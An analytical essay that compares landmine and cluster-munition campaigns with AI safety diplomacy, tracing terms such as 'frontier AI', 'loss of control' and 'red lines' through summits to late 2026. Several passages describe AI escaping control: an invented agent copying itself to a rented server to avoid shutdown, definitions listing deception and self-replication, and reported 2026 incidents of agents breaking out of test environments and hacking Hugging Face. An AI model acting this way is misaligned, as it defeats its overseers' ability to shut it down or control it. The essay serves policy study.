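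*New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (CEOBS, 2026) reports that the conference adopted a five-year action plan. *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (Agence Kampuchea Presse, 2026) cites Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine action centre, as saying that the conference also strongly condemned any use by any party. He accused Thailand of dropping six to seven million submunitions, including M85s, on Cambodia. That would be more than Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. The figure comes from one side of a border war, though the campaign's own researchers confirm that Thailand used the weapons. Neither country belongs to the convention, so Cambodia was holding Thailand to a standard that Cambodia has not accepted either.

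### Do bans make other weapons look better?

The draft action plan for Laos included a promise to "strengthen the stigma" against cluster munitions, with a count of the states that help to do so. Some academics think the stigma is part of the problem. Neil Cooper's 2011 paper *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization* argued that campaigns against a few "pariah" weapons suited the Western powers. By treating mines and cluster bombs as uniquely inhumane, the campaigns implied that the rest of the arsenal was acceptable, especially the expensive guided weapons those powers called precise. Meanwhile, governments kept selling aircraft, tanks and bombs under much looser controls.

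Parts of the record fit his argument. The cluster munition convention exempts the advanced sensor-fuzed weapons that Germany wanted to keep. The American tungsten warhead avoids the problem of duds, which had become the best-known objection to cluster munitions, but it still spreads lethal fragments over a wide area. People in that area when it bursts are hardly safer than before, although a farmer who ploughs the field a year later is much safer.

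Petrova also answered this criticism in a 2018 article on what she called immanent critique, or judging governments by standards they already claim to follow. When a government says that its wars spare civilians, campaigners can hold it to that claim for one weapon after another. By this argument, a ban on mines makes the next demand easier. Some campaigners did move from one weapon to the next, including Richard Moyes, who went from cluster munitions to explosive weapons in towns, then to nuclear and autonomous weapons.

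It is harder to show that a ban on one weapon made governments or voters more tolerant of others. Military spending and arms sales have risen since 2008, but the war in Ukraine is a more obvious cause than the cluster munitions ban adopted in Dublin that year. Cooper's critics can also ask what a broader campaign would have achieved. The closest example, the campaign against using explosive weapons in towns, targeted the weapons he thought earlier campaigns had left alone, and it ended in a non-binding declaration.

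## Where did the terms of AI safety diplomacy come from?

People who work for the companies that build AI helped write the vocabulary of AI safety from the start, along with academics, non-profit researchers and British civil servants. By contrast, the campaigners who named the harm done by mines and cluster munitions did not make the weapons. Governments first agreed on a text about the dangers of the most capable AI systems in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Across that text and later ones, they drew on the terms "frontier AI", "alignment", "loss of control" and "capability thresholds".

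All four have reached level three on the scale of uptake, some only in paraphrase. None appears in a treaty, including the first binding convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024.

### Two definitions of the frontier

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) called for government rules on "what we term 'frontier AI' models". The term meant any foundation model (a model trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper's examples of such dangers included helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon and evading human control through deception.

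Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their employers: four worked for OpenAI, two for Google DeepMind, one for Microsoft and one for Cohere's research arm. A ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper was not simply a company position, since it argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and considered requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

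The word "frontier" was already in circulation, although "what we term" suggests a new coinage. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post by a researcher in AI governance, points out that Shevlane and colleagues had written about models "at the frontier" in a paper on extreme risks that May. The first use of the full phrase is therefore uncertain. According to the post, "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction, while "frontier" was well received in Washington, where it recalled President Kennedy's "New Frontier". One person the researcher consulted associated the word with colonial expansion instead. Anderljung and colleagues had avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was already using it in draft legislation.

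Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition of frontier models, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, covered models that exceeded the most advanced ones at the time, and it did not mention danger.

A model can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose a model released in 2023 can teach a novice to make a nerve agent, and much better models come out a year later. It is still a frontier model under the researchers' definition, because it is as dangerous as before, but no longer one under the Forum's. Taken literally, the Forum's definition did not cover any model that its members were already selling, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing model. That July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained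 that "frontier model" was a moving target that kept existing models out of regulation.

### How Britain picked one

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million, to help the country adopt safe AI. On 7 September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the new name reflected the group's role in evaluating risk. UKTN (2023) reported an accompanying definition almost identical to the researchers'.

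Within weeks, officials had switched to the other definition. The UK government's scope paper for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), used wording very close to the Forum's.

| Date | Who | What counts as frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks" |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
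| Early September 2023 | British taskforce | Foundation models that might "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| September 2023 | British scope paper | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | The scope paper's wording, plus some narrow AI that could cause harm |

The officials added "match or", which brought existing models back into the definition. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

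The route from researchers and companies into official text is unusually clear here. The scope paper acknowledged that its definition built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". Sara Hooker of Cohere's research arm co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and reviewed the British discussion paper. Jade Leung of OpenAI, one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, later became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce.

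Without the phrase "frontier AI", governments would probably have written about "the most advanced foundation models", which means much the same. But the label helped define what the UK's summit was about. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts that British officials justified the meeting on the grounds that existing talks at the G7 and the OECD mostly dealt with other aspects of AI. The summit's scope paper left bias, misinformation and job losses to those talks. Officials could have limited the summit in the same way under another name, but critics would then have found it easier to question those limits.

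In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The declaration put "frontier" in inverted commas, but ministers at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, used the word without them.

"Frontier AI" has stayed at level three internationally. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which binds companies directly, regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use "frontier AI" as a legal category. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, which is almost the Bletchley wording. Legislators settled the act's main terms a month after Bletchley, so they may have borrowed the wording from there, or from the Forum's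 definition, which had been public since July 2023.

### Alignment with intent

"Alignment" is the oldest of the four as a technical term, and it came from academics and non-profits. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, named its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It is uncertain whether Russell or the institute first used the word in this sense. Companies took it up later, and OpenAI had a team working on it by the time governments became interested.

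The researcher Paul Christiano, who helped popularise the term "alignment", reviewed the British discussion paper and advised the taskforce. The paper's glossary defines alignment as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour are in line with "human values and intentions". In the Bletchley Declaration, governments kept intentions but left out values, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

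A model that carefully follows a fraudster's instructions is aligned with somebody's intent but hardly with human values. Governments as different as those of China and the United States would understandably prefer not to negotiate over whose values counted, though no public record shows that this explains the choice of terms.

The declaration's phrase then appeared almost unchanged in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which says that "international approaches" have identified risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals are the preamble of an EU law, so "alignment" has reached the equivalent of level four in European law, but it remains at level three between governments. In Seoul, ministers spoke of preventing the "misuse or misalignment" of frontier models, without explaining what a model should be aligned with.

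### Thresholds for capability and for risk

The idea that a developer should decide in advance at what point a model becomes too dangerous came from companies and the people who test their models. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to what its models could do. The same month the non-profit evaluator ARC Evals, now called METR, urged other developers to adopt similar policies. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, so the credit is hard to divide. The first use of the term "capability thresholds" is also uncertain.

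British officials picked up the idea within weeks. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) record a discussion at Bletchley of "Responsible Capability Scaling", including "defining risk thresholds".

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the chance of harm. A company sets a capability threshold if it promises not to release a model that can guide someone without laboratory training through making a known nerve agent. Testers can check this. A government sets a risk threshold if it decides that the chance of a mass-casualty attack with a model's help must stay below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the model gives each would-be attacker a one in 100,000 chance of success. If 100 people a year try, the annual chance of an attack is about one in 1,000, ten times the limit. If only five try, the chance is one in 20,000,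 and the same model is within the limit. The risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but it depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify thresholds at which "the level of risk" would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and also to define capabilities that could pose severe risks, according to the text reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Under this wording, a model may cross a threshold if its developer adds enough safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* nevertheless called the thresholds "red lines" in its headline.

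China joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not listed among the countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu, did join a parallel pledge by 16 AI developers. Each developer would publish the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", according to a UK government press release. In extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were more specific than the governments, but they would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

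The ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the statement from that summit included none. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic did publish frameworks with thresholds. The OECD also surveyed experts on thresholds.

European rules went further. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. This threshold is binding, but it uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the act published in July 2025, asks developers to define "systemic risk tiers" by what their models can do. Governments accepted the idea at level three but gave it other names,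 and the exact phrase "capability thresholds" remains largely company language.

### The phrase the host could not get agreed

The fear behind "loss of control" is older than the phrase. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". The House of Lords Library traces such concerns to the early days of computer science. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in an open letter whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Nobody has shown who first applied the phrase to AI.

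In their scope paper, British civil servants named two kinds of risk for the Bletchley summit to consider, misuse and "loss of control". At the summit, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired a discussion titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". Participants thought current systems were fairly easy to control, but that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat from future ones. In the chair's statement afterwards, the UK government listed loss of control among the most pressing potential harms.

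The Bletchley Declaration, which needed every signatory's agreement, contains only the clumsier "issues of control", not "loss of control". Ministers at Seoul also paraphrased, warning that models might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. Britain could use "loss of control" in texts it wrote as host, but the agreed texts described the same worry in other words. Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether a government objected to the phrase or someone thought the longer wording was clearer.

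In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, used nearly the same wording in his annual threat update. He warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library notes, but added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

"Loss of control" is at level three on the scale of uptake because it appears in a chair's text. It has also appeared in documents with more authority than a summit summary, but its meaning varies across those documents.

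### Four versions of "loss of control"

The British discussion paper of October 2023 describes two routes to loss of control instead of giving a single definition. People may hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until it becomes hard to take them back, or the systems may actively seek influence and reduce human control. The paper adds that many experts thought the risk very unlikely.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of independent experts wrote under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025. China's national cybersecurity standards committee wrote the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later.

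| Text | What loss of control is | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| British discussion paper, 2023 | People hand over decisions, or systems seek influence for themselves | Increasingly difficult |
| Chinese framework, 2024 | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | Not addressed |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" | "No clear path" back |
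| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not part of the definition |

An invented case shows how much the choice of definition matters. A company decides to shut down an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, but the agent first copies itself to a rented server. Engineers find the copy three days later and delete it. The case fits the European definition of loss of control because the engineers could not reliably shut the system down for those three days. It does not fit the safety report's definition because they had a clear way to regain control and used it. It partly fits the Chinese framework of 2024, which lists copying and acquiring outside resources. The framework also lists self-awareness and seeking power, and the agent showed no sign of either.

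In the second case, a country lets AI systems balance its electricity grid for 20 years. They work well, the engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without causing a blackout. This is the first of the two British routes. The safety report also discusses such "passive" scenarios, though it concentrates on systems that undermine control. The European definition fits the case awkwardly. People can no longer in practice shut something down, but most of the causes the code lists, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed, are model behaviors. The Chinese list does not describe the case.

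The differences partly reflect each text's purpose. The European code specifies which risks a company should assess before it sells a model, so it needs a definition that a compliance officer can apply to one product. The safety report had to summarise a scientific dispute and could reserve the term for the worst outcomes. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a discussion at Bletchley, chaired another. The phrase therefore probably reached the code from the same circle of people, who defined it for a different purpose.

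### What 失控 means

The usual Chinese equivalent of "loss of control" is 失控 (*shīkòng*), from the characters for "lose" and "control". It is an everyday word that people use for skidding cars, spreading fires and runaway prices. Its subject is normally the thing that is out of control, whereas the English phrase hints at a person who had control and lost it. The first Chinese framework used a more literal phrase, 脱离控制 (*tuōlí kòngzhì*), "to break away from control", and described it as a future possibility that nobody could rule out. The grid in the second case has not broken away from anything, so most speakers would probably not call it 失控.

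The 2025 revision made preventing 失控 ("loss of control") one of the framework's guiding principles. This moved the term from a list of distant ethical risks to the front of an official Chinese document. The framework guides developers and regulators but does not bind them.

Chinese official ethics guidelines of September 2021 already required AI to remain under human control at all times, and the government repeated the demand in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. China therefore did not import the phrase from the West. International discussion may have added the fears of self-replication and power-seeking, which resemble those in the English-language research. "Meaningful human control" has a similar history, since British ministers were promising human control before the campaign asked for it.

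"Frontier" has also become established in Chinese, usually as 前沿 (*qiányán*), which means the front line or leading edge. By June 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest) could refer to China's "frontier AI governance" as an established field.

### Paris, Delhi and Geneva

The later summits had other priorities. The Paris statement, which EU officials circulated as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025), uses none of the four terms. It was the first summit text to drop "frontier AI", which Britain had brought into diplomacy. It commends the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul, then turns to access, jobs and energy. Business Standard (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union supported the statement, but the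 United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

The United States and China endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. The declaration's passage on safety calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", terms that no government is likely to object to.

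The term "frontier" remained in use at Delhi in a side document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary promises, one to understand how people use AI and the other to test models in more languages and settings. Neither concerns dangerous capabilities, though Fortune (2026) still classed them as safety commitments. By then, "frontier" mainly identified which companies were making the promises.

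The UN General Assembly had already adopted its own wording, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, in a consensus resolution in March 2024. In 2025 it created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The first dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 participants. 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the dialogue's four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, building capacity and closing divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. None of the four terms appears in these themes, though "human oversight" is loosely related to "loss of control".

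UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for safety to come first, especially the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He was talking about manipulation and abuse. On the eve of the meeting, UN News had asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm", in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), carried by Global Issues. The Bletchley Declaration had used nearly the same phrase.

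When a speaker in Geneva did use "frontier models", he was referring to something poorer countries lack. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, argued that the uneven development of frontier models and computing infrastructure left the global South unable to assess or audit AI for itself. At Bletchley, the term had been associated with danger. Both uses fit the same definition, since the most capable models can be both dangerous and worth having.

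## Have AI safety campaigners worked the way the weapons campaigners did?

Researchers, companies and officials put "frontier AI" and "loss of control" into summit texts with little help from the public. Since 2023, AI safety advocates have also campaigned publicly, mostly by publishing short statements signed by many well-known people. One campaign's organisers cite the bans on mines and nuclear weapons as precedents.

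### Five appeals

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory stopped. Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message but asked for a summit instead of a pause.

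Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it contained no specific commitments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out to the European Parliament that September, and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted it the week before the Bletchley summit. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction, so "extinction" got no further than level two there.

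In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about any of this. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and put the onus on developers to show that their systems would not cross these lines. The Vienna draft on cluster munitions had shifted the burden of proof in much the same way, but there a government had to persuade the other delegations. The scientists did not specify whom a developer would have to convince.

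On 22 September 2025 the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, and more than 300 have signed now. The organisers offer examples of red lines but endorse none, which makes the call easier to sign. Even so, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed without fully accepting the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities.

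A month later the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

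### An old phrase with a new subject

Diplomats used "red line" long before these campaigners did, to mean a limit whose crossing would bring consequences, as when President Obama warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons. An earlier attempt to bring the phrase into AI policy had failed. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worked on its "red lines", the uses that Europe should never allow. He wrote in April 2019 that members from industry had insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines mentioned "critical concerns" instead.

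In January 2021 about 60 digital rights groups asked the European Commission to include red lines in its planned AI law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, but calls them "prohibited practices" rather than red lines. In substance, these bans are the furthest any AI red line has got.

The European groups wanted to ban certain ways governments and companies use AI on people, while the scientists in Beijing worried mostly about what AI systems might do by themselves. The Global Call's organisers cover both concerns and also borrow from the weapons campaigns. One ban they give as an example covers weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control". The call warns that such control over advanced AI in general will become harder. Article 36 had applied the phrase to individual attacks, but the call's broader use doesn't specify what each judgement of control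 should cover.

### What the deadline produced

The Global Call gave governments 15 months, one more than Canada had allowed for the mine treaty. But Canada's foreign minister could host the signing, while the organisers could only propose steps towards an agreement. They hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and compile a fuller list at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, they hoped, states would either pass a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or launch them in a ministerial statement. The Delhi declaration used broader language instead, and red lines were not among the themes in Geneva.

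The phrase "red lines" did reach senior officials. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification, at a time when several states were promoting their own AI initiatives (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Türk has no vote, so his call does not count as a state speech.

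Two weeks later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did von der Leyen. They called for mandatory testing before release and for reports of serious incidents to be shared. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

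A capability threshold is weaker than a red line. Governments expect companies to cross a threshold and plan to meet when that happens, whereas anyone who crosses a red line has broken a rule. The two are easily confused, as in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), where the Norwegian broadcaster NRK printed a summary in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits.

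On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better reporting of incidents. The declaration uses the phrase "loss of control", which ministers had only paraphrased at Bletchley and Seoul, but not "red lines" or "superintelligence". It lists the initiatives it builds on, including the Norwegian and Finnish call but not the Global Call.

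One promise the companies made in Paris does come close to an example on the organisers' website, a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose control of them. The companies promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". That covers the easier cases, but not a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers.

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines or begun negotiating them. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres had set a new target of a global framework for managing AI risk by late 2027.

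The organisers can still claim some access. They held six workshops in six months with representatives from seven countries, three of which (Canada, Denmark and Singapore) signed the September call. Norway and Finland are not among the countries they name. Some of their other claims are doubtful. In their account of progress since the launch, they mention Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, and list the American vice-president, JD Vance, as a supporter of binding international guardrails. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

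In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre gave a different reason for acting. Warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Elon Musk had led him to contact colleagues abroad. He remarked that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products.

### Point by point

| | Mine and cluster munition campaigns | AI safety campaigns |
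|---|---|---|
| Victims and field data | Survivors who campaigned, hospital records, counts of duds | Mostly forecasts, then break-ins by AI agents in 2026 |
| Coalition | Deminers, surgeons, survivors, human rights groups | Scientists, former ministers, over 90 organisations, some AI company staff |
| Sponsoring state | Canada for mines, Norway for cluster munitions | Norway and Finland, from September 2026 |
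| Negotiating forum | The CCW, then talks among willing states | Summits and UN meetings with no mandate to negotiate |
| Object to ban | A device that lawyers could define | Uses, behaviours, or a technology that does not yet exist |
| Who coined the words | Campaigners and diplomats in close contact, or older law | Researchers and companies, and diplomats for "red line" |

The evidence changed most in 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The leaders who signed the September call cited such incidents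 near the start of their text.

This showed that the makers' precautions had failed outside the laboratory, as the duds in Lebanon had shown for cluster munitions. But it gave campaigners no bodily injuries to point to, and Keck and Sikkink argue that these help campaigns most. The Global Call's supporters can point to victims on one subject, the safety of children. That subject and loss of control were among six that came up at every workshop. The organisers say the subjects came up "independently", but they ran the workshops themselves.

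Unlike the early mine campaign, the Global Call has the support of organisations inside the main rival powers. Its signatories include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. But it has far fewer people who deal with the harm in their daily work, as the mine campaign's surgeons and deminers did.

Støre, who started the cluster munition talks in 2006 by offering a treaty process, offered only an appeal on AI in 2026. His partner this time, Finland, had left the Mine Ban Treaty eight months earlier. When an NRK interviewer asked what an appeal changes, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded the point and replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had. Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* that a Norwegian professor, Morten Goodwin, said the appeal had no real power.

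The absentees explain some of the caution. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the call by 22 September. Britain, France and Japan later joined the Paris Declaration, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement through the G20. The mine treaty worked without the great powers because its members had mines to give up. Most of the states behind the September call have no leading AI developer to restrain, but they do have customers, and the EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there. A treaty among willing states could therefore reach American developers through their sales abroad, whereas the mine treaty never reached American mines.

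No forum yet exists for negotiating such a treaty. States discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that military AI more broadly has received growing attention since 2023 in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits.

The lack of a definition is less unusual. Norway also got governments to commit to banning cluster munitions that caused "unacceptable harm" before anyone had settled which ones did. But everyone knew what a cluster munition was, and the governments had set their own deadline.

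### Experts or lobbyists?

Perhaps the weapons campaigns are the wrong model. In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whose knowledge governments need when they face a technical problem they do not understand. The members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler traced how American strategists and scientists developed the ideas behind nuclear arms control, and how those ideas spread to their Soviet counterparts and shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

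IDAIS looks much like Adler's case, with Chinese scientists in place of the Soviets. The term "frontier AI" also fits his case, since it passed from expert papers to officials.

Shared beliefs about cause and effect are harder to find. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is a large share, but the rest put the chance lower. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear. The doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons were also experts, but nobody seriously disputed what they knew about burns and hospital capacity. AI safety campaigners have also collected signatures from actors and set governments a public deadline, which advisers in Haas's sense do not usually do.

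A less flattering reading is that the industry is behind much of this. Strict rules may keep smaller rivals out, and a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. The company heads signed the extinction sentence, and Støre credits such people with prompting him. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the September call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body. In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and six other companies signed a declaration next to heads of government, whereas no mine manufacturer had a comparable place in Ottawa.

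This reading fits the extinction sentence much better than the other appeals. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, which would have required a sacrifice from them. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* contrasted the Global Call's demand for binding rules with the preference of OpenAI, Meta and Google for voluntary ones. Some of these companies' staff did sign the Global Call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September 2026 more than 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down, which would be an odd request if they were lobbying for the industry.

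Company heads were also calling for a slowdown by then, so the duties they accept are a better test than their public calls. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Declaration, four months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Under the declaration, companies support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets each company carry on as before.

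### Banning something before it exists

Advocates of red lines sometimes point to pre-emptive bans, above all the one on blinding lasers. They are right that governments have banned a weapon before it had victims, and that a danger like extinction would leave no later opportunity for a ban.

A soldier can tell a blinding laser from a rangefinder, but developers would use much the same chips, data and methods to build superintelligence as to build next year's ordinary model. They often learn what a model can do only after training it. By agreeing not to build superintelligence, they would also give up their main commercial goal, whereas few armies had planned around blinding lasers.

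The organisers of the Global Call mention another precedent, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, but it is a discouraging one. Governments tried and failed to negotiate a treaty, and the non-binding declaration that followed passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Some of the red lines are no longer pre-emptive. The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had at least part of that ability. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the line had been crossed. For dangers of this kind, the mine ban is the closer parallel, since campaigners can use what has already happened as evidence.

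### Inspectors for AI

An "IAEA for AI" is attractive because it would supply that missing referee. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like it for superintelligence in May 2023, and Guterres welcomed the idea weeks later. The Global Call's organisers suggest a technical body on the same model. Guterres still uses the comparison, but more loosely. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he lists nuclear energy with aviation and medicine as technologies people trust because governments held the makers to account.

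The analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency correctly implies that rivals need not trust each other if a third party can check their compliance. Advanced chips, at least, can be counted, as uranium can. The agency, founded in 1957, also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully while it inspects them, and many poorer countries want a similar bargain, in which they accept oversight in return for access to AI.

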